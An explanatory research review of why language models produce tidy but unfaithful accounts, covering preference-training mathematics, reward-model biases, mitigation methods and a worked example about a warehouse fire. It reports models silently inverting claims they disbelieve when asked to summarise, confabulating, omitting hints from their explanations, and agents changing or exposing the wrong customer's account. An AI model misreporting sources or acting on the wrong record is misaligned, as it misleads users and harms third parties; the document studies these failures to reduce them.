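Likelihood training teaches models to assign higher probability to coherent events. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* tested this with 25 pairs of short stories. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger after being introduced as either a strict vegetarian or someone who never worries about her diet. All six models assigned sentences like the one about her order a lower probability, on average, in the incoherent versions.

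The models' internal states separated the two versions of the stories better than their answers did. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell the versions apart. The table shows the range of probe accuracy across the six models. Guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe at the critical sentence | 80–96% |
| Probability of the critical sentence | 69–88% |
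| Probe at the end of the story | 60–82% |
| The model's own coherence rating | 52–77% |

The comparison favours the probes, which were trained on labelled examples and applied at exactly the right sentence. The models had to rate a whole story without either advantage. Reasoning did not solve the problem, and one reasoning model flagged harmless details, such as a man exercising before and after his walks.

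The probes may also have detected surprise instead of incoherence. A third version of each story explained the apparent contradiction, for instance by revealing that a friend had confused Mary with someone who was vegetarian. The cheeseburger was then unexpected but coherent. The probes could distinguish these stories from the incoherent ones only 41% to 64% of the time.

If models respond to surprising facts and contradictory ones in much the same way, they might give too little probability to an awkward fact that belongs in the account, such as the neighbour's statement in the warehouse file. The study cannot show whether they would leave it out, because the models did not write or summarise anything. A statement already in the prompt is also much easier to predict than one the model must produce unaided.

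### Brief guesses and elaborate inventions

Psychiatrists distinguish different kinds of confabulation, which a single error rate would count together. In 1987 Michael Kopelman studied patients with Alzheimer's disease and with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. He separated spontaneous confabulations, which are confident and elaborate, from provoked ones, which are shorter wrong answers to direct questions. *The Character of Confabulation*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, applies the distinction to a language model.

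It uses three measures: how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words (a confident model concentrates it on a few), how much the model elaborates on its answer, and the gap between its reported and actual confidence. The researchers applied these to 200 responses that a small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters gave to trivia questions. The resulting categories agreed well with hand labels for 50 responses (an agreement score of 0.71).

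With reasoning switched off, the model refused to answer 69% of the time. With reasoning on, it attempted every question and confabulated in 66% of its responses (29% spontaneous, 37% provoked). Its accuracy also rose from 3% to 17%.

Both conditions used the same questions, so the difference in results came from the model's mode, not the evidence. But reasoning mode also leads a model to write more and, in this case, to stop refusing. Either change could produce more elaborate errors without any tendency towards coherence. The elaboration measure also does not distinguish a connected false story from a long list of false details.

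## Does preference training reward tidy accounts?

At best, pretraining gives a model the same mix of tidy and untidy accounts as its training text. Preference training can greatly shift that mix even when judges only slightly favour one kind, so it matters a lot which kind they favour.

### How training magnifies a slight preference

Researchers usually describe judges' choices with the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a reward, and the difference between two rewards determines how often judges choose one answer over the other. *RewardUQ* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in reward models, gives the formula as

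P(a ≻ b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The left side is the probability that a judge chooses answer a over answer b, and r is the reward. Answers with equal rewards each win half the time.

Training then looks for a model π that earns a high average reward without moving too far from π₀, the model it started from:

maximise E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving them. The best possible solution is

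π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO aims for the same solution without fitting the reward separately. If judges choose answer a over answer b in a share s of comparisons, the two formulas combine to give

new odds of a against b = old odds × (s/(1 − s))^(1/β)

Suppose someone asks a model why a small brewery closed in 1911. The true answer is that sales had fallen, the owner was ill, and nobody recorded the reason. A tidier but false answer is that the owner's sons quarrelled over their inheritance and ruined the business. Before preference training, the model gives the false answer 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9.

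If judges choose the false answer in 60% of comparisons, s/(1 − s) is 1.5. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises them to about 6.4 to 1. The model then blames the sons 86.5% of the time. The table shows how this result changes with the judges' preference and the penalty weight.

| Comparisons in which judges choose the false answer | Final share of false answers, β = 0.1 | Final share of false answers, β = 0.5 |
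|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 45% | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 55% | 45% | 14% |
| 60% | 86.5% | 20% |

If judges prefer the true answer 60% of the time, training divides the odds of the false one by the same factor of 58, which almost eliminates it. The mathematics therefore amplifies whatever judges reward and has no built-in bias towards tidy accounts.

Real training rarely reaches this optimum, because it stops after a limited number of steps and has to fit many requests at once. The rewards are also estimates. *RewardUQ* points out that standard reward models give each answer a single score and ignore the uncertainty from learning on limited data. If judges were evenly split about the brewery but the reward model wrongly estimated that 60% preferred the false answer, the optimum would still be 86.5%.

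### What human judges reward

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined what human judgments measure, at a time when people supplied most of the comparisons for preference training. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 texts, including news summaries and how-to guides, and another group rated the texts' quality. Refusing to answer lowered the ratings most. Factual errors and unfaithfulness (misrepresenting information in the request) lowered them much less. Factual errors take more work to find than refusals, and the crowdworkers agreed with one another far less about factual errors (0.64 out of 1) than about refusals (0.94).

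The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or authoritatively, and compared crowdworkers' judgments with their own checks of a sample of the texts. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors and misrepresentations when the writing was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts. The models are now obsolete, but this result concerns the crowdworkers' judgment.

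More assertive texts also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, though better answers may simply sound more assured. The prompt for cautious texts asked for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" response, as if from someone unfamiliar with the topic. The true account of the brewery need not sound like that, because a historian can state firmly that no record gives the reason. The experiment does not show how crowdworkers would rate such an answer.

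Some choices may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot from the wording of the question. In data on which requests to a model are harmful, excluding the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. They accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But a judge who cannot check why the brewery closed may not have one, and might choose whichever account reads better. Training would magnify that choice just as much as an informed one.

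### What reward models and model judges reward

Reward models learn from such comparisons, and they penalise expressions of doubt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including some of the best available, on questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They compared plain answers with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should favour the hedged version when the answer is wrong, but all five favoured the plain one. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over the wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

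Emphasis does not seem to increase reward. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express confidence, describes reward models that scored plain statements above those with words such as "definitely", and gave negative scores to those with hedges. This pattern would favour changing "may be" to "is", but not "is" to "certainly is". The hedges in these tests expressed the model's own doubt, so a reward model could score a hedge from the source, such as a radiologist's "may", differently.

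Reward models could also penalise an honest account for its length, since an account that reports two conflicting versions is often longer than one that picks a side. Fein and colleagues had a model expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 171 words to 477. Several newer reward models then scored a wrong solution of ordinary length above the correct one more often, apparently because their training had overcorrected an older bias towards long answers. The expansion added only wording, though, and reward models might penalise extra evidence less.

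None of these experiments varied how connected an account was. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) came closer. It used GPT-4o in place of a reward model to compare explanations that reached the same answer after a hint in the prompt had swayed the model writing them. GPT-4o favoured explanations that left out the hint over those in which the model acknowledged it, in 63% of comparisons for a Gemini model and 71% for a Qwen model. Leaving out the hint arguably makes an explanation tidier, because the answer then appears to follow from the reasoning alone. But the hint had no bearing on the question, so GPT-4o may also have favoured these explanations because they were more relevant.

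In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models that predict whether a mathematical solution is correct. Deleting the problem from the input changed the scores less than altering its numbers or replacing it with another problem. When a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions, hiding the problem lowered average accuracy only from 66.5% to 66.1%. Without selection, accuracy was 64.4%.

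Xu and colleagues conclude that these reward models mainly assess coherence. That seems too strong. A solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem, so deleting the problem may remove little information. In mathematics, consistent working is also good evidence of a correct answer, whereas a consistent story about the brewery could easily be false. These models also learned from correctness labels, not preferences.

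A direct test would compare accounts that are equally true, equally long and equally confident, and differ only in how well their parts connect. There seems to be no published test of this kind from 2025 or 2026, so much of the case that preference training rewards tidy falsehoods rests on argument. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that training on human preferences makes models indifferent to truth, because raters reward fluency and helpfulness and truth has no effect on the reward. The paper reports no experiment, and its claim is too sweeping, since Hosking's crowdworkers did give lower ratings to texts with factual errors, though by less than they should have.

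### Documents that models disbelieve

The most detailed evidence on how preference training affects faithfulness comes from Zahraei and colleagues. Using FaithConflict, a set of paired documents, they showed that models report a claim less faithfully when they disagree with it. The team also tested versions of the same models from successive stages of training, which shows when this tendency appeared.

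Both documents in a pair use the same template of about 264 words, which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by many institutions. In one pair, the conclusion is that the Earth orbits the Sun in one document and that the Sun orbits the Earth in the other. The template makes both claims sound equally credible, so a model can reject the false one only by relying on what it learned in training. The task is to write a one-sentence summary.

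A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim at full strength, even if it adds a separate note that the claim is wrong. The FaithGap is the difference between two rates:

FaithGap = faithful summaries of claims the model agrees with − faithful summaries of claims it rejects

Both rates are percentages, and a model that always summarizes its source faithfully has a gap of zero. A model judge classified each summary as faithful or unfaithful, and it agreed with the majority of five human annotators on all 100 summaries in a sample.

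The collection has 386 pairs on safety subjects such as vaccines and ethnic stereotypes, 248 on plain facts and mathematics, and 306 on contested questions such as immigration policy. The contested questions serve as a control because models should have no firm belief about the answers.

### The gap before and after DPO

Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 are open model families whose developers released a version after each stage of training. SFT came first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as the solution to an equation. The table gives the FaithGap in percentage points after each stage.

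| Model | SFT | DPO | Later reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during DPO in all four models. In Tulu-3 70B, the share of faithful summaries barely changed for claims the model agreed with, from 97.1% to 96.7%, but fell from 92.9% to 65.5% for claims it rejected. This model's gap rose from 7.5 to 63.4 points on safety subjects and from 5.7 to 21.0 on facts and mathematics, but stayed close to zero on contested questions, so DPO did not make it worse at summarising in general.

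The later reinforcement learning narrowed the gap by about three to four points in two models and left it almost unchanged in the others. Rewarding a model for solving equations does not directly train it to report what a document says when the document contradicts the model's own answer.

In the most serious failure, which Zahraei and colleagues call silent inversion, the summary gives the opposite of the document's claim with no sign of a change. One document claimed that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. GPT-4o described the study as "refuting" that claim, although the prompt required it to report only what the document stated.

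The next table shows how Tulu-3 70B summarised claims it rejected, before and after DPO.

| Summary | All subjects, SFT | All subjects, DPO | Safety subjects, SFT | Safety subjects, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 92.9% | 65.5% | 90.9% | 36.3% |
| Weakened the claim, for example to "alleges" | 3.5% | 3.6% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| Openly labelled or corrected it | 0.8% | 6.9% | 0.5% | 11.9% |
| Silently reversed it | 2.8% | 23.9% | 6.2% | 46.9% |

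The researchers describe this as a shift from visible hedging to silent inversion, and write that DPO "trains away the hedges and disclaimers" that would have exposed the change. Across all subjects, hedging was slightly more common than inversion after SFT and much less common than inversion after DPO, but hedging itself did not decrease. On safety subjects, hedging doubled, open corrections became more common, and neither version of the model had been adding separate disclaimers. The additional inversions mostly replaced faithful summaries. Inversion was already the most common failure on safety subjects before DPO.

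Silent inversion may depend on how forceful the source's claim is. When the team gave seven models 328 real social-media posts containing health misinformation, the models misreported 37% to 46% of them under the ordinary prompt. Hedging was the main failure. Only two of 4,592 responses, including those with step-by-step reasoning, silently reversed a claim. Claims in online posts are often less formal than those in reports of large studies, so a model can distance itself from them without reversing them. The high inversion rates on the templates are therefore weak evidence of how often models reverse ordinary sources.

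### Training without the safety examples

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that DPO widens the gap because, in its comparisons, a faithful summary of a harmful claim counts as the worse answer. A model that learned to avoid repeating such claims might also avoid them when summarizing. To test the role of safety training, the team trained models from Llama 3.1 8B on the Tulu-3 data, with and without the examples that a classifier linked to safety. They repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training the same.

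| Training data and stage | Gap on safety subjects | Gap on facts and mathematics | Gap on contested questions | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, SFT | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| All data, DPO | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| No safety examples, SFT | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| No safety examples, DPO | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety examples reduced the final gap on safety subjects by 7.5 points but widened it by 4.2 points on facts and mathematics. Safety training seems to play a smaller role in unfaithfulness on safety subjects than the researchers claim when they call it a primary driver. On those subjects, DPO still added 18.0 points to the gap without the safety examples, compared with 23.3 with them. Over the whole collection, it added 11.5 points without them and 12.1 with them.

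The classifier may have missed some safety examples, but it evidently removed most of their effect, since the DPO model's score on safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4. The ordinary comparisons must therefore also widen the gap. One possible explanation is that judges usually prefer factually correct answers. A model that learns this from ordinary questions might correct a source when asked only to report it.

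Zahraei and colleagues' measurements of a reward model lend this idea some support. They used a reward model released with the other Tulu-3 models to score 1,880 pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses written from fixed templates. For false claims about plain facts, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth, the faithful response scored higher only 23.1% of the time. Such a preference rewards factuality at the expense of faithfulness, which is nearly the opposite of indifference to truth.

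But the same reward model favoured the faithful response for mathematical errors, and in about 85% of pairs overall. On safety subjects, it scored the faithful response higher in 78.6% of pairs. The average advantage was 0.78, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 69% preference. Training on that preference alone should have made models more faithful on safety subjects, but DPO made them much less faithful.

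The templates may partly explain the mismatch. When the researchers paired faithful and unfaithful summaries that models had actually written, the unfaithful ones on safety subjects scored slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest that a correction written by a model earns reward for being fluent and well organised, even though it misreports the source. They did not vary the quality of the writing to test this.

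DPO also learns directly from the comparisons, without using this reward model, so the reward model is only a rough guide to what the comparisons favour. The researchers acknowledge that they have not separated the effect of DPO itself from that of the data. The data clearly matter, since the gap roughly halved when they repeated the DPO stage with faithful summaries as the preferred answers.

### Whether the changed claims are tidier

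FaithConflict gives good evidence that preference training of this kind can make models less faithful, because the gap widened in every model line the researchers followed and in their own training runs. The paper gives much weaker evidence that preference training rewards narrative coherence, since changing a claim in these documents rarely makes the account more coherent.

Changing a summary to say that a study refutes a claim, rather than confirms it, doesn't make the summary more connected or settled. Weakening "confirmed" to "alleges" makes the claim less settled. Neither change therefore meets the first condition for a coherence-driven error. Both make the summary fit better with what the model has learned about the world, which is closer to Fisher's narrative fidelity than to coherence.

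The documents also give a model little to tidy. Each contains one central claim, with no namesakes to merge, no conflicting witnesses and no missing cause. Any general habit of tidying would probably affect both documents in a pair, and because the FaithGap subtracts one rate from the other, the effect would cancel out.

The effect also seems to depend on firm disbelief, since the gap almost vanished on contested questions. Most errors in earlier sections involved claims that a model had no reason to reject. No model could have had a prior belief about whether the two Martin Kellers were the same man, and agreement with a scientific finding did not explain why models stated it more firmly.

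Reward models' penalty on hedges is more relevant to those errors, because dropping a hedge makes an account more settled. If they also penalize doubts reported from a source, preference training could encourage language models to remove those doubts. Even then, the reward would be for sounding certain, and a list of unconnected assertions could earn it as easily as a story.

Researchers would not need to train new models to test whether preference training rewards coherence, because the SFT and DPO versions of Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 are public. They could give both versions of each model the same files of conflicting records and ask for a list of facts and a continuous account of the same length. If DPO increased mergers and invented causes in the continuous accounts but not in the lists, that would be the first good evidence that preference training strengthens coherence-driven errors. An equal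 increase in both would suggest a more general loss of faithfulness, like the one FaithConflict found.

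## Methods that keep an account faithful

Most people who use a language model cannot retrain it, so their easiest protection is a better prompt. They can also check a draft against its sources or change the tools that supply the model with records. Researchers have tested these measures and new kinds of preference training, but each test usually covered only one kind of error.

### Asking the model to be faithful

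Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one after another, to their prompts for rewriting scientific findings: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and don't change how certain the text sounds. Together, these reduced the share of rewrites with altered certainty from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news versions.

The instruction about certainty mainly changed the direction of the errors. With the original prompt, 26.7% of paraphrases sounded surer than their source and 23.9% sounded less sure. With all three instructions, the figures were 19.4% and 20.7%. The errors now nearly cancel out on average, but that doesn't help someone who reads an overstated finding. Some of the remaining changes in certainty may be the judge's mistakes.

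These instructions take almost no effort to add, so they are worth including. To prevent more of the errors, Belem and colleagues suggest generating several rewrites and rejecting any that express more or less certainty than the source, but they have not tested this.

Instructions helped even less when sources conflicted. Liu and colleagues compared three prompts for reports on contentious subjects. One did not mention disagreement, the balanced prompt asked the model to hedge and acknowledge conflicts, and the strict prompt added rules such as attributing information and avoiding definitive claims unless the sources agreed. The table shows the share of contested claims (CS-C), where lower is meant to be better.

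| Model | No mention of conflict | Balanced prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

The balanced prompt lowered the share by one or two percentage points, and Qwen3 did worse with the strict prompt than with no instruction. But ConflictScore can penalise a report for attributing each side of a dispute separately, so the strict prompt may have improved the reports in ways the score did not capture.

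### Showing a model the conflicts in its answer

Liu and colleagues also used ConflictScore to correct answers. They gave models questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, each with two possible answers and ten Google results. After answering, the same model checked its response against each page for conflicts, then answered again with the conflicts pointed out. For comparison, another version only instructed the model to consider the evidence carefully.

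The table gives the accuracy of each version. The last two columns cover only questions where the check found a conflict.

| Model | Ordinary answer | Careful prompt | After feedback | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% | 37 of 50 | 5 of 171 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 16 of 43 | 8 of 207 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% | 25 of 39 | 7 of 182 |
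| Qwen3-30B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 20 of 41 | 3 of 184 |

Feedback improved every model, by 1.0 to 4.1 points over the ordinary answers and by 0.8 to 2.2 points over the careful prompt. The models also corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than they spoiled of their right ones, which suggests they weren't merely switching answers at random. However, only the feedback version gave the models a second attempt, and that alone may have helped.

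Feedback can do harm when most of the sources are wrong. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After the feedback, it changed its answer because several official-looking pages said chewing gum was illegal. ConflictScore gives every page equal weight. Having gpt-oss-20b assess the pages' trustworthiness first raised its accuracy only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

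The experiment also measured factuality, since the model had to choose one answer. It does not show whether the same feedback would make a model report a disagreement it could not resolve, such as the one between the guard and the neighbour in the warehouse file.

Checking every claim against every source is slow. A report with 20 claims and ten sources needs 200 comparisons. Liu and colleagues took about six hours to check 2,293 single claims with Claude Haiku 4.5, or nearly ten seconds per claim. Checking all the sources at once is faster but often less accurate, because models tend to overlook contradictions in a long prompt.

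### Separating support from assumption

A claim can rest on an unsupported link even when no source contradicts it. The Grounded Monitor, which Hu and colleagues built after their experiments with misleading feeds, checks for such links. A model first labels how each post bears on a claim. A post "grounds" the claim if, assuming the post is accurate, it would establish the claim on its own, and is "abductive" if it only makes the claim plausible. The other labels are for posts that undermine the claim or are irrelevant.

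The monitor then discards the abductive posts and checks whether any remaining post grounds the claim. It raises an alarm if the feed as a whole strongly promotes the claim but no single post grounds it. In one example, posts about delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers suggest that an airport has closed but don't establish it, whereas a post quoting the official closure notice would.

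The alarm went off for 91.1% of the misleading feeds and only 4.4% of ordinary feeds about the same events. Hu and colleagues then tested whether the alarm helped four models judge 158 rumours and 80 true claims. When it went off, the models received a warning that no post directly supported the claim. They could also answer "uncertain", which counted as not accepting the claim. Their accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points in feeds with the real names and by 5.6 to 13.7 points in feeds rewritten with fictional ones.

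These gains are less impressive than they look. About two thirds of the claims were rumours, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored 66.4%. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% on the fictional feeds, and each scored lower on the real ones. The test also added the warning and the "uncertain" option at the same time, so the warning may not explain all of the improvement.

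The monitor's main weakness is that it checks posts one at a time, so it could flag a valid conclusion that depends on several posts, as in the earlier example of the lamp in the cellar. It found a grounding post for only 38.8% of the true claims. Models handled conclusions that depend on several posts well in the synthetic tests, but a model that acts on every flag may lose some of that ability.

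Hu and colleagues propose an extended monitor that would list the premises a conclusion needs, match each one to a post and check the steps between them. Until such a tool exists, an alarm is better treated as a reason to recheck a claim than to reject it.

### Keeping namesakes apart

Preventing entity conflation can take much less computation if the check comes before any writing. *mimeo*, a tool that compiles a named expert's public work into a file for AI agents, uses one web search and one model call to decide whether a name is ambiguous. If it is, the user chooses the right person. If no user is present, the program stops and prints the setting that would identify the right person. The whole process averages about 38 model calls, so the check adds little to the total.

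*mimeo* also compares quotations with the saved text of their sources, which removed 41 of 311 extracted passages (13.2%) in eight runs. The finished files contained two invented quotations out of 36 without this check and none out of 34 with it, though one of the 34 had the wrong source. Even after the right person is chosen, a later page may be about someone else, and the check can't detect this. It confirms only that the words appear on the page, not who said them.

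For agents that change customers' records, the design of the lookup tool matters more. Zhao and colleagues compared four lookups in the shop where two customers shared a name and zip code. The original returned only the first match, and another returned every match. A third, masked version did the same but hid part of each street address. The fourth, a street check, returned nothing until the user gave a street that matched one of the accounts.

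The table shows the results when the user knew their street, as shares of conversations averaged over both orders of the customers. The third column covers data such as emails and full addresses.

| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, masked | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
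| Street check | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Agents completed 66.0% of the tasks when only one customer had that name, so the street check did not lower the completion rate. Its two zeros follow from its design, because the agent never sees the other account. With masking, agents often read out the options to help the user choose, and this revealed the other customer's street name in nearly two thirds of the relevant conversations, though masking otherwise looks nearly as good as the street check.

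The street check works only if the user is truthful and knows the street. Anyone else who knows it could pass, so a real shop would still need to verify the customer's identity. Asking a question helps only if the answer distinguishes the accounts. The two newest models tested in the shop made 14 changes after raising a doubt about the account. Ten of those changes came after an answer that could not identify the right customer, and none came after an answer that did.

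A cautious prompt is a poor substitute for a better lookup. When a search reported two matches but showed only one, telling the earlier agents to do only what the user's words authorised reduced how often they acted from 54% to 9%. But when there was only one record, the same instruction reduced how often most agents acted by more than 20 percentage points.

### Correcting preferences during training

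Preference training can reward a false answer if judges chose it over a true one. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* with F-DPO, a version of DPO that also uses a label for whether each answer is factual.

For a chosen answer a and a rejected answer b, ordinary DPO minimises the loss

L = −log σ(βm), where m = log(π(a)/π(b)) − log(π₀(a)/π₀(b))

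The symbols π, π₀ and β have the same meanings as in the previous section. The margin m measures how much more the model favours a over b than it did at the start. The margin begins at zero, and the loss falls as m grows.

F-DPO gives each answer a label h, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. The difference between the labels is

Δh = h(b) − h(a)

If Δh is −1, the judges chose a false answer over a factual one, so F-DPO swaps the two. In the brewery example, this would make the true account the preferred answer even if the judges had chosen the story about the quarrelling sons. After the swaps, F-DPO minimises

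L = −log σ(β(m − λΔh))

If both answers have the same label, Δh is 0 and this is ordinary DPO. If only the preferred answer is factual, Δh is 1, and the model has to favour that answer more strongly to offset λ.

With the paper's λ of 100 and an illustrative β of 0.1, the handicap doubles the initial push towards the factual answer and, more importantly, keeps it strong. When m reaches 30, ordinary DPO pushes at about 5% of its maximum strength, while F-DPO still pushes at over 99%.

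Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven models on 45,000 pairs. They generated false answers for some of the pairs by adding errors to correct answers. GPT-4o mini supplied the labels and later scored the trained models' answers. The table shows the share of answers that scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
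| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models less factual. F-DPO did better than DPO in every model, although Gemma-2-2B still ended up worse than it began. Both parts of F-DPO helped. In Qwen2.5-14B, swapping alone reduced the error rate from 8.0% to 3.6%, the handicap alone to 3.2%, and the two together to 0.8%.

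Results on other questions were mixed. F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. On AlpacaEval, a general set of 805 requests, the differences were small, and Qwen3-8B's error rate rose from 1.7% before training to 3.0% after F-DPO. Using the same judge for training and scoring may have inflated the main results, though the judge's scores correlated well with people's scores on a sample (0.8).

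The labels are a particular problem for accounts with gaps. The labelling prompt told GPT-4o mini to count vague, incomplete or unverifiable answers as hallucinated, so it might reject the true brewery account for giving no reason for the closure. If it rejected both accounts, the judges' choice would stand. If it accepted the story about the sons, F-DPO could reverse a correct preference and then reinforce the false one.

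F-DPO also rewards agreement with facts about the world, which could encourage a model to correct a source when it should only report what the source says. Zahraei and colleagues targeted faithfulness more directly by repeating DPO with faithful summaries as the preferred answers, which roughly halved the gap.

### Combining logic with fluency

Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *RLearner-LLM*, chose the preferred answers with two automatic scores instead of human judges. Their models had to explain the answers to multiple-choice questions in biology, medicine and law. One score, S, is a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the explanation logically implies the correct answer. The other, V, is a language model's rating of the explanation's quality from 1 to 5. In its simpler form, the combined reward is

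H = 0.5S + 0.5(V − 1)/4

Suppose a terse but logical explanation has S = 0.9 and V = 2, while a polished but empty one has S = 0.1 and V = 4.5. The quality rating V alone would favour the polished explanation, but the combined reward favours the logical one, by 0.58 to 0.49. The reward includes the quality rating because a model trained only on S might learn to repeat the answer in short, clumsy sentences.

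DPO on these comparisons raised the logic score in 11 of 15 combinations of model and subject. Llama 2 had the largest gains. Its logic score on one set of biology questions rose from 0.06 to 0.32, though its quality rating fell slightly, from 3.20 to 3.07. Qwen3-8B's logic score fell in three of the five subjects.

The evidence that the improvement came from combining the scores is weak. On one set of biology questions, Qwen3-8B scored 0.196 before DPO, 0.142 after training on the logic score alone and 0.137 after training on the quality rating alone. The simple combination scored 0.139 to 0.141, no better than the logic score alone. A stricter version, which also penalised length and required the explanation to cover the answer, scored 0.182 to 0.186, still below the score before DPO.

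Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier that helped choose the training pairs also produced the final logic scores. A separate judge, GPT-4o mini, preferred the trained Qwen3 to its earlier version in 95% of comparisons, but it preferred its own answers to the trained model's just as often. The researchers attribute the second result to a bias towards long answers. GPT-4o mini's answers may also have been better, or it may have favoured its own writing.

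The logic score also has a serious limitation for accounts of events, because it measures whether an explanation leads to a given conclusion without checking that the explanation is true. If the conclusion were that Martin Keller, who had been dismissed, set the warehouse fire, inventing a motive and a van could raise the score. To reward faithfulness, the classifier would instead have to test whether the source implies each claim in the account.

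### Checking the warehouse story

The tidy paragraph about the fire contains several kinds of error, so it needs more than one check. A person can do the checks by hand, starting by grouping the claims according to whom they describe. The man who was dismissed and the man who hired the van have different ages, so the same "he" cannot refer to both.

The next step is to compare each claim with each item in the file. A dash means the item does not address the claim.

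| Claim in the paragraph | Guard | Neighbour | Warehouse | Hire firm | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keller was a forklift driver | – | – | Supports | – | – |
| He lost his job in February | – | – | Supports | – | – |
| Keller hired a white van on 2 March | – | – | – | Supports | – |
| A van left the yard before the smoke | Supports | Contradicts | – | – | – |
| It was the hired van | – | – | – | – | – |
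| There was petrol on the floor | – | – | – | – | Supports in part |
| Keller set the fire | – | – | – | – | – |
| He did it in revenge | – | – | – | – | – |

The rows show which claims lack support, and the columns show what the writer left out. The neighbour's column contains only a contradiction, so her statement is missing from the paragraph.

The third step is to compare how certain each version sounds. The paragraph dropped both the laboratory's "may" and the laboratory's warning about the small sample. In the file, the guard "told police" about a van, but the paragraph says he "saw it leave", which presents his statement as fact. The paragraph also changed "shortly before" the smoke to "minutes before", which is more precise than the file.

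Finally, the checker marks each link as stated or inferred.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| The van left before the smoke appeared | Stated by the guard, but the neighbour denies that any vehicle left |
| The dismissed man hired the van | Inferred from the name, but the ages differ |
| The hired van was the van in the yard | Inferred from the colour and date |
| Keller started the fire | Inferred, since no item names a culprit |
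| The dismissal was his motive | Inferred |

An inferred link is not always wrong. That the file describes two Martin Kellers is also an inference, because no single record mentions both men, but the ages support it well. A corrected paragraph can give the ages and let the reader see why:

> A fire damaged the warehouse on the night of 3 March, and the file does not establish how it started. A guard at the next site told police that a white van left the yard at about 9.40 pm, shortly before he noticed smoke. A woman who lives opposite told them she had watched the yard all evening and no vehicle left. A hire firm in the town had rented a white van to Martin Keller, aged 52, on 2 March. The warehouse had dismissed a forklift driver of the same name in February, but he was 34. Nothing in the file connects the hired van or either man with the fire. Residue on a floor sample may be petrol, but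 the sample was too small to confirm it.

The new version is 131 words, and the original was 52. It has no main character, motive or ending, and the reader has to keep track of two men and two witnesses who disagree. The sentences about the Kellers also seem to lead nowhere, which makes the paragraph feel badly organised.

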